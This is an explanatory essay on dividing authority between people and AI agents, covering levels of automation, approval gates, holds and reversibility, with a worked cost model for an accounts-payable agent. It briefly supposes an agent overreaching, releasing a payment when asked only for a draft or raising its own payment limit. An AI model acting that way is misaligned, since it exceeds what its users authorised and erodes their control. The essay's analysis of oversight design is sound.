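# Human-AI teaming: delegation, latitude and reversibility in professional work

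## What delegation, latitude and reversibility mean

Human-AI teaming is the study of people and AI systems that work on the same task and depend on each other to finish it. Much of it comes from human factors, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines. The field's older cases are pilots with autopilots and operators with industrial control systems. Its newer subject is the AI agent, an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, sending messages or changing records. Anyone who uses an agent has to decide what to hand over, how much the agent may do before it must ask, and what happens when it gets something wrong.

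In an accounts department, for example, an agent might read each supplier invoice, match it to an order, draft a payment and queue it for the next payment run. Once the run begins, the agent or a person releases the queued payments one by one. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearly identical agent, which may schedule an invoice for payment on its own but needs a manager to sign before any money leaves. A mistake in a draft can be fixed quickly, while a mistake in a release may be permanent.

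### Delegation and latitude

Delegation means giving another party a task and the authority to carry it out. For example, a clerk delegates by letting an AI agent enter a supplier's bank details, but not by asking a chatbot whether an invoice looks odd.

Authority can also shift without anyone deciding to move it. Wiles and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to approve, and real authority, the effective control that comes from having the initiative and the information. A finance manager who signs payments that the agent has prepared and summarised keeps all of the formal authority, but how much real authority she keeps depends on whether she ever checks the details behind the summaries.

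Latitude is what the agent may do without asking, and it depends on two settings. Action scope is the set of things the agent can affect, such as a folder of drafts, the payment queue or the bank account. Freedom from approval is how much the agent may do within that scope without stopping at an approval gate, where the system must wait for a person's consent.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate the two settings with a pair of imaginary agents. One can call only a calculator, but it runs in the background and processes large volumes of sums with no supervision. The other has many tools and keeps going back to its user for feedback. They call what the tools make possible "agency" and the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user "autonomy". Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, turn the same pair into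 the axes of a chart for people who design such systems, and two of the positions on it carry over easily to the accounts department:

- An agent with read-only access scans the ledger every night for duplicate invoices and posts a list. Nobody approves anything. Its action scope is narrow and its freedom is wide.
- An agent connected to the bank releases a payment when a clerk tells it to, and never otherwise. Its action scope is wide and its freedom is close to nil.

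On a single scale from manual to automatic, the kind engineers have used since the 1970s, the duplicate-checker would rank as the more automated of the two agents. The scale would not show that only the other agent can send money to the wrong account.

Autonomy is how far the delegate acts without human involvement. It is a little broader than freedom from approval, because people can also be involved by planning, correcting and watching. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report mainly about military work, recommends asking "autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what". A spacecraft component that puts itself into safe mode when its sensors detect trouble is highly autonomous for that one protective action. Similarly, a department might let its agent freeze a suspicious payment on its own but not let it release one.

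Feng and colleagues treat an agent's scope and its freedom as things designers can set separately. Safin and Balta respond that in practice one constrains the other, because people catch fewer errors when they are less involved, so an agent that works alone needs a scope small enough for it to handle reliably. That seems to me like sound engineering sense, though they argue for it rather than measure it.

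 The curves on their chart are qualitative sketches, as they acknowledge.

An agent's action scope is what it is able to do, which can be more than anyone wanted done. An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what its user asked for or authorised. If the clerk asks for a draft and the agent releases the payment because its login allows it to, that is overreach, even if the amount is correct and the invoice was due.

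### Reversibility

Reversibility is how fully, easily and quickly people can undo the effects of an action. Safin and Balta insist that it depends on the action, not on who authorises it. A director's signature makes a payment legitimate without making the money any easier to get back. Among an agent's changes to outside systems, they class drafts, pending records and editable fields as easy to undo, and final submissions, official records and payments as hard to undo.

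Their test covers technical means and cost. Whether an undo works in practice also depends on the people around the action, which makes four questions:

1. Can anyone technically undo the effect?
2. What does undoing it cost, in money, labour and delay?
3. Will anyone notice the error in time?
4. Does undoing it reach the other people whom the action affected?

An edited draft does well on all four, provided somebody reads it before it is sent on. Until then, the old wording can be restored with a click, and nobody outside the department has seen the new wording.

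A sent email is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. The sender can follow it with a correction, but the recipient may already have read the original and acted on it. Safin and Balta class email as reversible in one of their worked examples, where an agent in a public body sorts incoming documents and emails each to the responsible unit, because the person who receives a misdirected item can catch the mistake. That is reasonable for internal sorting, but noticing a mistake is different from being able to undo it, and the reasoning fails when the content is sensitive. If the accounts agent emails one supplier's prices to a competitor, the harm is greater if the recipient reads the email closely.

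That email has disclosed the prices to a competitor, and no later message can undo that. Some leaks can still be remedied. A department that leaks a password can change it, which makes the leaked one worthless, but it has no similar remedy for a leaked list of salaries.

Whether a released payment can be reversed depends almost entirely on who received it. A regular supplier who gets paid twice may credit the extra payment against the next invoice, which makes up the department's loss, but a fraudster won't return the money. Even a full refund can leave the fourth question open, because the refund goes to the department, and the supplier who should have been paid may have been short of money in the meantime.

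The recovery window is the time in which someone can still notice an error and undo it with acceptable effort and loss. Designers can lengthen it through what Safin and Balta call write staging, in which the agent creates a provisional record and a separate step later makes it official. The payment queue works this way, since staff can cancel a bad payment by deleting a line until the payment run begins. A queue that empties automatically every Friday gives the department this window without requiring anyone to approve the payments. An approval gate directly before an instant transfer does require consent, but leaves no window afterwards. How much delay is worth accepting for a longer window depends on how serious the errors would be.

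Revoking an agent's authority to act does not undo what it has already done. If the department discovers at noon that its agent has been paying a fake supplier, it can cut off the agent's access to the bank in minutes, but this only prevents further payments and does not recover the morning's. Cutting off access in the middle of a run may even create a new problem by leaving some suppliers paid and others not. The National Academies take a well-known list of conditions for "meaningful human control" from a NATO working group: freedom of choice, the ability to influence the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system and its surroundings will do. All five concern steering the system, so a department could meet them all and still have no way to recover a payment.

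### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People can go wrong with a system in two directions.

| | The person follows the system | The person rejects it or does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The system is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Following a system includes leaving its work unchecked, which matters more with agents than with systems that only give advice. For example, a clerk who never opens an agent's payment queue has followed the agent on every payment in it.

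Two older terms from human factors describe different ways that people come to over-rely on a system. Automation bias is giving an automated suggestion more weight than the other evidence warrants, as when the clerk sees that the purchase order contradicts the agent's figure but uses the agent's figure anyway. Complacency is monitoring a system less closely than its error rate warrants, as when the clerk never looks at the purchase order. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) attributes a similar pair of causes to Lee and See (2004): misjudging what a system can do and ceasing to verify it. Approval gates can also cause approval fatigue, a decline in attention when a person is asked to approve many actions.

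The table sorts decisions by how they turned out, so a decision in the over-reliance cell was not necessarily careless. If the agent rarely errs and its errors are easy to reverse, a clerk can sensibly check only a sample, even though the clerk's decisions will occasionally fall in that cell. Over-reliance is also easier to detect than under-reliance, because it leaves a wrong payment for an auditor to find. Under-reliance mostly wastes staff time on redoing correct work, which few ledgers record.

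### Teammate or tool

Researchers disagree about whether to call an AI system a teammate. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement to two visions from the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider saw the computer as a colleague that joins in decisions, while Douglas Engelbart saw it as an extension of the person who controls it.

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, draw on research on human teams, whose members share at least one goal, hold distinct roles and depend on one another's work. From it they derive five requirements for a team that includes a machine. The machine must have agency, meaning the capability and authority to act on its own judgement, which is more than action scope. It must communicate, and do so in a way that lets people understand its intent. People and machine must share mental models, or compatible pictures of the task and of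 who does what, and their work must be interdependent. The paper gives the example of a pilot who sets the autopilot much as one picks a floor in a lift, but would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does, but with the drone has to give up control and count on its help. By these criteria the accounts agent is a borderline case, because its work and the clerk's are plainly interdependent but it is much less clear that they share a picture of the task.

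The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known opponent of the teammate metaphor. Shneiderman (2021) argues that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do, "because they, not the machines, are responsible". He thinks talk of partners and collaborators encourages designers to imitate people rather than give users control, and he prefers "supertools". Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, holds that a good design can combine high automation with high human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) lists reversible actions among the features of a supertool. His examples of failure include stock market flash crashes and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. These may show the danger of automation that people cannot control, but they do not show that anyone's choice of metaphor contributed.

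The National Academies committee considered Shneiderman's objection but kept the team metaphor, mainly because interdependent work needs coordination, and more of it as the machine becomes more capable. If an agent is queuing payments to a supplier while a clerk is disputing that supplier's last delivery, each needs information from the other, unlike a worker and a hammer. Calling the agent a tool does not remove that need. The committee also denies that "team" implies equal authority or responsibility, since soldiers have long worked in teams with dogs. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, reports a related complaint that people who prefer the word "tool" treat "a teammate of humans" as if it meant "a human teammate".

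The committee, too, notes general agreement that the human should be in charge, so the camps differ less in practice than their rhetoric suggests. McCarthy describes a third group that drops both words in favor of "joint activity" and measures how well people and machines perform together. Bruni et al., who build such systems, call the whole debate "quite sterile".

Part of Shneiderman's worry can be tested, namely whether the label changes how carefully people check. Wiles and colleagues gave managers in finance and human resources identical documents with planted errors, and told them that the author was an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass's summary of the study, reports no statistically significant difference overall among the 813 reliable responses. But among managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisational charts, as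 23% of the 1,261 managers surveyed reported, the AI "employee" label cut error detection by about 16% relative to the "tool" label, and managers placed more of the accountability on the AI system. This gives Shneiderman's worry some support, but only under particular conditions. The study randomised the labels but not the firms, so something else about those firms could explain why the label mattered there, and the paper is still a preliminary draft.

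*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) tested in four studies whether people attribute more responsibility to a human who works with an AI than to one who works with another human. In a bank-loan scenario with serious harm, the difference was about 14 points on a 100-point scale. This result and the seemingly opposite one above can both hold, because this paper compared an AI partner with a human partner, not two names for the same AI. In interviews for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers grew uneasy when a language model began to feel like a collaborator because, as one put it, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". They found the collaborator framing productive for brainstorming and early design, where the output was provisional and a person would interpret it before anything depended on it.

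Different kinds of evidence on delegation are useful for different things. Theory derives conclusions from stated assumptions. Controlled experiments isolate the effect of a single change, often on artificial tasks with little at stake. Usage records show what people did, though seldom why, and surveys show what people believe about their own habits. Accident reports reconstruct a failure in detail but leave out the times the same arrangement worked. Professional rules record what a trade or a legislature decided, but they don't prove that the rules work.

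## Models of how people and machines divide authority

### Dividing the work by task

The oldest model still in use is a list of eleven statements comparing the abilities of people and machines, which the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues set out in 1951 when writing about air navigation and traffic control. They judged people better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, holding information briefly and reasoning deductively. A designer who follows the list breaks a job into functions and assigns each to whichever does it better. In the accounts department, the agent would do the arithmetic and the clerk would handle the disputed deliveries.

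Some of the list's entries are out of date, since language models can now read invoices in unfamiliar layouts, but a designer could update them. A more serious objection is that the list treats functions as separable, as if moving one left the others unchanged. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) write in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Suppose the department moves invoice matching from the clerk to the agent and leaves her to judge whether to pay. When she did the matching, she learned which suppliers overcharge and which orders tend to arrive short. Now she has to judge without that knowledge, and she also has to check the agent's matches, a task the original division did not include.

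Researchers still cite the Fitts list despite decades of such criticism. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, argue that it has lasted because it meets six criteria for judging scientific theories, including plausibility and interpretability. That may well explain the continued citations, but a designer still has to work out how each reassignment affects the remaining tasks.

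### Ten levels of authority

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Instead of giving each function wholly to one side, they described ten ways for an operator and a computer to share it. Their original table fills three pages, and later authors usually print a condensed version, which runs roughly like this:

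| Level | What the computer does | What the person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The choice and the action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The choice and the action |
| 4 | Recommends one option | The choice and the action |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Consent |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects in time | A veto, for a limited period |
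| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Knowledge of what happened |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | The right to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Whatever the computer reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

Authority passes to the machine in steps. At level 5 the computer takes over execution, and at level 6 it no longer needs consent. The move from 5 to 6 probably matters most in daily work, because an action now goes ahead if nobody responds. If the finance manager is ill for a week, a level 5 agent makes no payments, while a level 6 agent pays everyone in the queue, including any fraudsters. A payment queue that runs automatically every Friday is at level 6, since staff can delete lines until the run begins. From level 7 onwards the person can only learn about an action, not prevent it, and by level 9 the computer decides whether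 to tell them.

Sheridan and Verplank meant the scale to describe the options, not as a method for choosing among them. A designer can use it to find the point at which a system stops needing consent, but a single number describes a job with several parts poorly. Engineers at MIT were then building an undersea system called SUPERMAN that let an operator record a routine for taking a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the thread and the arm turned it again. The computer repeated this test without consulting the operator until the nut came free, but the operator had written the entire plan and could stop the arm with a button. The computer's authority was therefore near the top of the scale for the pulling and at the bottom for the plan.

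### A level for each stage

Parasuraman and colleagues address part of this problem by splitting a job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The designer picks a provisional level for each stage and considers how it would affect the people involved, particularly their workload, situation awareness, vigilance and skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, and may lower the level on either ground.

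For the accounts agent, a designer might arrive at this:

| Stage | What the agent does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Opens every invoice and order without asking, and lists the files it cannot read | High |
| Analysing | Compares prices and quantities, and flags mismatches | High |
| Deciding | Proposes one amount and one payment date, which the clerk can change | Middling (4 on the ten-level scale) |
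| Acting | Queues the draft without asking, but releases the money only when a manager approves | High for queueing, 5 for releasing |

The department can then automate nearly all of the tedious reading and still require consent for the payment. This agrees with the advice of the National Academies committee, which expects AI that assembles information for people to be the most useful and the least likely to make them lose track of what is happening. People lose track most when AI runs a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it.

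A moderate level of automation at the later stages does not protect against errors at the earlier ones. If the agent misses a credit note while gathering documents at the first stage, the manager, whose approval gate is at the fourth, sees an amount that agrees with the order and approves it.

Experts also favoured mixed levels in *Designing by Degree*, which presents three designs for dividing control of an uncrewed naval vessel. One delegates tasks throughout, another delegates goals throughout, and the third varies the level of delegation between the stages of a decision. The experts judged the third design the best match for operational, regulatory and technical realities. Their judgement is informed opinion rather than a measurement of how crews perform with the designs.

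The last row of the accounts table needed two levels because "acting" covers both queueing a payment and releasing it. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, argues more generally that the four stages are a coarse grouping of specific tasks. He considers it less precise to call information gathering "highly automated" than to say that the system chooses how to direct the sensors and reports its choices to the operator.

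### Delegating as a supervisor would

Miller's alternative starts from the way a supervisor hands work to a subordinate. The supervisor gives the subordinate a task, some authority to decide how to do it, and some resources to do it with. This produces what he calls a delegation space with three dimensions, which he illustrates with travel arrangements:

- **Abstraction** is how broad the task is. "Get me to LAX on Monday" leaves more to the subordinate than an instruction that specifies the booking site, a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel.
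- **Authority** is how independently the subordinate works. One assistant needs approval for every booking, while another simply hands over an itinerary with the tickets.
- **Aggregation** is how many resources the subordinate controls. An assistant who can commit $5,000 of the company's credit has more than one who must refer any decision over $100.

Authority here is much the same as freedom from approval, and aggregation is one part of action scope. Neither setting covers abstraction. Two accounts agents could have the same tools and approval gates but differ greatly if the clerk gives one a fixed procedure for each invoice and tells the other only to keep the suppliers happy.

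Playbook, which Miller developed with Raja Parasuraman, applies the idea to uncrewed aircraft. The operator calls a "play", as a sports coach does, and planning software fills in the details. Miller's example is "Overfly target", which means getting an aircraft with a suitable sensor close enough to a target to take images of it. The operator can issue that single command and leave the choice of aircraft and route to the software. They can also command the parts in turn ("Achieve Airborne", then "Fly to Target") or dictate the route waypoint by waypoint. The operator decides each time how much to specify, and can set limits on how the software carries out the rest.

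Miller also proposes seven degrees of authority to replace the ten levels:

1. *Full*: the subordinate does the task and need not report.
2. *Inform*: it must report, but the supervisor cannot intervene.
3. *Override*: it goes ahead unless the supervisor steps in.
4. *Approval*: it makes a plan and waits for consent.
5. *Recommend*: it proposes a plan, and the supervisor decides which plan to follow and who carries it out.
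6. *Monitor*: the supervisor plans and acts, and the subordinate offers criticism.
7. *None*: the supervisor has not delegated anything.

Different parts of one play can carry different degrees of authority. The subordinate might need approval to launch an aircraft but have full authority over its flight to the target. Similarly, a finance manager could give her agent full authority to match invoices, require it to report each payment it queues, and require her approval before any payment is released. Miller acknowledges that a supervisor's override may come too late or may itself destabilise the system.

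This model requires a designer to build a hierarchy of tasks shared by the operator and the software. The National Academies committee cites studies in which Playbook delegation reduced operators' workload, even in conditions that the plays did not fit. It also notes that researchers had not yet combined plays with more advanced AI. The analogy with today's agents is therefore loose. A play has a known structure, whereas an agent built on a language model often works out its own steps from a request in ordinary language. A clerk who types "sort out the overdue invoices" has delegated at a high level of abstraction, but without a shared breakdown of the task.

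### Changing the level during a task

Under adjustable autonomy, the division of authority can change during the work, so the designer must also decide who may change it. In *adaptable* automation, the kind Playbook offers, the operator sets the level. In *adaptive* automation, the system sets it, perhaps in response to a critical event, a drop in the operator's performance or a physiological sign of strain. People can anticipate and prepare for changes they make themselves, as the National Academies committee observes, but they may be too busy to make them when they most need help.

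The committee's example of adaptive automation is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over a fighter when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The system has saved pilots' lives, though it may also make them complacent. This task suits machine control unusually well because a pilot seconds from impact has no time to consider a request for approval.

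An accounts agent is rarely in that position, and it matters a good deal whether such an agent is reducing its own authority or increasing it. Stopping to ask about an unfamiliar supplier reduces the agent's freedom and usually causes a delay. A payment limit, however, does not constrain the agent if it can raise the limit whenever the queue grows long. The collision system does increase its own authority, but only for one protective manoeuvre.

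Teams can also agree beforehand on when to change an AI system's autonomy. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes tiers of autonomy for AI systems in office teams, with measurable criteria for moving a task up or down, so that neither the agent nor a hurried clerk makes the decision. Bara has not yet tested the scheme in the field.

Taking back control can itself be difficult. When a SUPERMAN operator interrupted a routine, the hand controller and the mechanical arm were often in different positions, and the software needed a separate takeover state to realign them. A clerk who interrupts an agent's payment run has a similar problem, because she must find out which suppliers the agent has already paid before she can safely do anything else.

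### The case against levels

Some researchers would rather drop levels altogether. The National Academies committee traces the criticism to the Defense Science Board (2012), which advises the US Department of Defense, and to Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) and Dekker and Woods (2002). These critics object that levels have little scientific grounding or practical use, fix the division of work in advance, and treat people and machines as substitutes for each other. The last objection repeats the old one to Fitts. A move from level 5 to level 6 usually changes the work that each party does, even though it looks like only a transfer of authority.

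Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed coactive design as an alternative that starts from interdependence. For each part of a job, the designer works out who could do it, who could help, and what each party would need from the other. The answers become requirements for the system, so that each party can observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it when necessary.

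In a common form of invoice fraud, a supplier appears to have changed bank accounts. The agent can compare the new details with the old ones faster than the clerk can, but the clerk can telephone someone she knows at the supplier. So the agent has to show her exactly what changed and hold the payment until she has called. A designer who knew only that the release was at level 5 might build an approve button but leave out the supplier's telephone number, even though her approval is of little use unless she makes the call.

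Kaber and Endsley replied to the critics in separate papers in 2018. In the committee's summary, they argue that levels define the vague word "semi-autonomous" and can change over time. Levels also let researchers study systematically how automation affects people, as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) did with intermediate levels. And anyone who introduces automation has to decide how much control to give it, whatever vocabulary they use.

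The committee considers the criticism refuted, which seems too strong, and Endsley's role as its chair is relevant here. The replies answer the charge that levels must be fixed and make a fair case that levels are useful in research, but they do not show that a level captures what each party needs from the other. The committee itself finds a shortage of methods for analysing human-machine interaction in detail, and it lists the work of Johnson and colleagues among the promising efforts to supply them. A designer can reasonably use a level to settle who must consent, and then use coactive design to find out what that person needs to see.

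### The user's role with an AI agent

People have continued to devise new levels for AI agents despite the dispute. Feng and colleagues define five, each named after the role of the user. In their running example, the user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. The AI model, its tools and its computer also stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

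| Role of the user | What happens | How the user can steer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on request | Directs everything |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and reads reports while the user analyses the data | Edits the agent's work, or takes it over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads, and asks which literature to explore further | Pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
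| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle, such as a login screen, or an action that needs consent | Supplies passwords, approves or refuses |
| 5. Observer | The agent produces the whole report | Reads the activity log, and has an emergency off-switch |

The third and fourth roles, consultant and approver, are more alike than they appear in the table. A user acting as a consultant might describe what the final report should contain, while an approver confirms or rejects a format the agent has already chosen.

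*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five roles to help organisations sort their agents by risk, and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels. The role names can mislead, because a rival scale that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also covers uses "consultant" for an AI that works only when a person invokes it. Two people who agree to build a "consultant" agent could therefore have nearly opposite systems in mind.

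The approver role creates much of the difficulty for working life. The agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need consent, which Feng and colleagues concede may be hard, and the user has to consider those actions before approving them. They point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval poses a similar risk to one that can earn it without approval. These agents are at different levels of autonomy, so the level alone does not establish how dangerous an agent is.

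They also propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A tester would first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it missed the required success rate, a user would start approving and rejecting actions, then give advice, and so on until the agent succeeded. The least help it needed to succeed would determine its level. This procedure is hard to reconcile with their claim that autonomy is independent of capability. An incompetent agent that never asks for anything is highly autonomous by their definition, but it would fail the first round and miss the top level.

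### Crossing autonomy with action scope

The five roles leave open what the agent can affect. Safin and Balta keep the roles, except that their observer can intervene in the work as well as watch it, and cross them with five levels of what they call agency. This is close to action scope, though they also count the information that an agent can reach:

1. The agent works only on material that the user supplies.
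2. It uses safe local tools, with no access to outside systems.
3. It reads outside sources but cannot change them.
4. It makes outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records.
5. It makes outside changes that are costly to undo, such as final submissions and payments.

The grid improves on the earlier models mainly by separating its last two levels. Queueing a payment is level 4 and releasing it is level 5, whoever approves. A designer can therefore see from the grid that an approval gate reduces an agent's autonomy but does not change its action scope.

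Safin and Balta offer the grid as a design proposal. They have not measured whether organisations that use it make fewer or cheaper mistakes, and they leave validation to future work. They describe four example configurations, towards the corners of the grid:

- In the *baseline*, with little scope and little autonomy, a person supplies a document, gets a summary back and copies it into another system by hand. They see almost no value in deploying an agent this way.
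- The *supertool* has wide scope and little autonomy. An official triggers each step, and the agent then updates a database record or sends a formal notice.
- The *autonomous monitor* has read-only access and high autonomy. It scans new legislation continuously and posts briefings for a supervisor to read.
- The *transformative agent* has wide scope and high autonomy. It might carry out an entire procurement process, writing to official records at each step, while a person watches but does not sign off on individual actions.

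They regard the last as the most valuable and, for now, the hardest to justify, because of technical limits, invented outputs and legal requirements.

Write staging, as in the payment queue, is one way a designer can move an agent around the grid. It lowers the agent's scope, because a level 5 change counts as a level 4 change while it is provisional. The method needs a system of record that accepts provisional entries, or an extra layer in front of it, which adds delay. Staging only postpones the final step, so the designer still has to decide who or what takes it. The department keeps consent if a manager releases the payment queue, but has only a veto if a timer does.

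Escalation lowers an agent's autonomy only when the agent judges that it should not continue alone, for example because the documents conflict or its confidence falls below a threshold. A checkpoint stops the work at the same step every time. Escalation spares people many routine approvals, but it relies on the agent's assessment of itself, so an agent that is confidently wrong will carry on. A limit inside the payment tool, which Safin and Balta call tool fencing, avoids this weakness because the bank connection can block any transfer above a set amount, however confident the agent is.

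Safin and Balta illustrate this trade with a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the responsible units. An expert could have confirmed every dispatch at a checkpoint, but as the classifier improved, the designers left the checkpoint out of the working system and had the agent escalate only the items it was unsure about. The decision sounds sensible, but the paper does not give the error rates needed to judge it.

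Their other example is a tool that matches applicants to public funding programmes. In advance, an agent turns each programme's written criteria into executable eligibility rules and saves them to a database without anyone approving each rule. Safin and Balta place these writes at level 4, among the changes that are easy to undo, yet they later describe the challenge as managing "the risk of irreversible rule generation". Both descriptions are partly right. Staff can correct a faulty rule in minutes once they find it, but an applicant whom the rule wrongly rejected may have missed the deadline by then.

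## How reversibility changes the cost of delegating

A designer who has placed an action on Safin and Balta's grid still has to decide whether to add an approval gate. A gate catches some errors but takes up a person's time on every action, including the correct ones. A short calculation can weigh the errors caught against the time spent.

### A rule for approval gates

Suppose an agent is about to do something, such as release a payment. The calculation needs six quantities:

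- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that someone notices the error within the recovery window.
- *u* is the cost of an error that someone undoes in time.
- *L* is the cost of an error that nobody undoes in time.
- *c* is the cost of one review.
- *h* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches.

An error that goes through then costs, on average,

E = d·u + (1 − d)·L

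Without a gate, each action carries an expected error cost of p·E. With one, the reviewer stops a share *h* of the errors before they do any harm, which saves p·h·E per action, and the department pays *c* every time. The gate therefore pays when

p·h·E > c

Reversibility enters the rule through E, which is small only when errors are both easy to undo (low *u*) and likely to be noticed (high *d*). People who notice an error that is hard to undo are still left with the damage or the work of repairing it, and even an easy undo goes unused if nobody notices the error.

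### A draft and a payment

In this illustrative example, the agent gets 2% of its actions wrong, people notice 95% of errors in time, and a reviewer catches 60% of errors at a cost of $3, the price of a few minutes of a manager's attention. The two actions differ only in the costs of an error.

| | Draft | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if undone in time (*u*) | $5 | $2,000 |
| Cost if not (*L*) | $200 | $20,000 |
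| Average cost of an error (*E*) | $14.75 | $2,900 |
| What the gate saves per action (*p·h·E*) | $0.18 | $34.80 |
| Does a $3 review pay? | No | Yes |

The result for the draft is hard to overturn. Even a reviewer who caught every error would save only 30 cents per draft. With a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, the agent would have to get about a third of its drafts wrong before the gate paid for itself.

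The gate on payments is worth keeping until the agent's error rate falls below about 0.17%, or one payment in 580. A department that wants to remove it on that ground would have to see about 1,740 payments in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the rate was that low, and somebody would have to check every one of them properly.

Approval fatigue can remove the benefit much sooner. If the reviewer's catch rate drops from 60% to 5%, the gate on payments saves $2.90, less than the $3 it costs. Experiments are needed to determine which of these rates is closer to the truth for people who review AI agents.

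### Adding a hold

A hold delays an action for a set time, during which anyone can cancel it but nobody has to approve it. A payment queue that empties every Friday is one example.

A hold lowers *u*, the cost of undoing an error caught in time. Chasing money that has left the bank might cost $2,000, while deleting a line from the queue might cost $20. With *u* at $20, the average cost of an error falls from $2,900 to $1,019. The table gives the expected cost per payment, including any review, first with staff watching the queue and then with nobody watching, so people notice only half of the errors in time.

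| Safeguards | People notice 95% in time | People notice 50% in time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $58.00 | $220.00 |
| Approval only | $26.20 | $91.00 |
| Hold only | $20.38 | $200.20 |
| Both | $11.15 | $83.08 |

When staff watch the queue, the hold alone works better than approval alone, without requiring a signature. When nobody watches, the hold barely helps, because most of the cost comes from errors that nobody cancels. Approval does much better in that column, but only if the reviewer still catches 60% of errors. If a tired reviewer catches only 5%, approval alone costs about $212 per payment. A department that installs a hold therefore needs to assign someone to read the queue.

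Lowering *u* is partly an engineering problem. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) collects advice from people who deploy agents. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends that an agent leave critical steps, such as a database update, to a fixed script that also writes an "undo file" recording either the original state or the exact operation that would restore it. The software company Rubrik sells a feature that takes snapshots of files, databases and settings so that customers can roll back an agent's changes. Devvret Rishi, who manages Rubrik's AI business, warns that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. His warning is somewhat more credible because it concedes a limit of his own product. This difficulty is also why a hold has to come before the transfer.

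Better models do not necessarily improve *d* or *u*. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews research on agents that act on software, other people and physical equipment. It finds stronger evidence of what agents can reach and do than of how well anyone can verify the results or recover from failures. It also finds that many tests of recovery take place in settings that the experimenter can simply reset. The paper proposes, as a heuristic, widening an agent's action scope only where evidence supports, among other things, failure detection and safe recovery. This fits the rule well, since a department may have good figures for how often its agent is right but none for how often its staff notice the agent's mistakes.

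### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers also reject some correct actions. Suppose the manager wrongly refuses one correct payment in twenty, and each refusal costs $50 in queries and apologies. This adds about $2.45 to the average cost of a payment, and the gate still saves money by a comfortable margin. If each wrong refusal cost more than about $650, for example because a supplier stopped a shipment, the gate would lose money.

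*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) provides a fuller method that accounts for such mistakes. It compares the expected value of having a person or a machine watch for failures. This requires the rates at which each misses real failures and raises false alarms, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. The method can also compare two versions of an automated system.

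An accounts department might have to choose between two settings for software that flags suspicious items. The lenient setting misses 40% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct items. The strict setting misses 10% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct items. Each false alarm costs $5, and 2% of items are wrong. For drafts, the lenient setting costs 17 cents per item and the strict one 52 cents. For payments, the lenient setting costs $23.25 per item and the strict one $6.29. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but missing an error in a payment costs so much more than missing one in a draft that the department should accept ten times as many false alarms for payments.

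The rule also leaves out delay. A payment that waits two days for a signature may miss an early-payment discount, whether or not the payment is correct. If the delay costs a steady amount, a designer can add it to *c*. A delay that occasionally causes a disaster needs separate treatment.

Linked errors are a more serious omission. The same feature often fools everyone who checks the work, but the table of safeguards is based on the assumption that an error the reviewer misses is as likely as any other to be discovered later. A misplaced decimal point is obvious to both the manager who approves an invoice and the clerk who reads the queue, but a convincing fake invoice can deceive them both.

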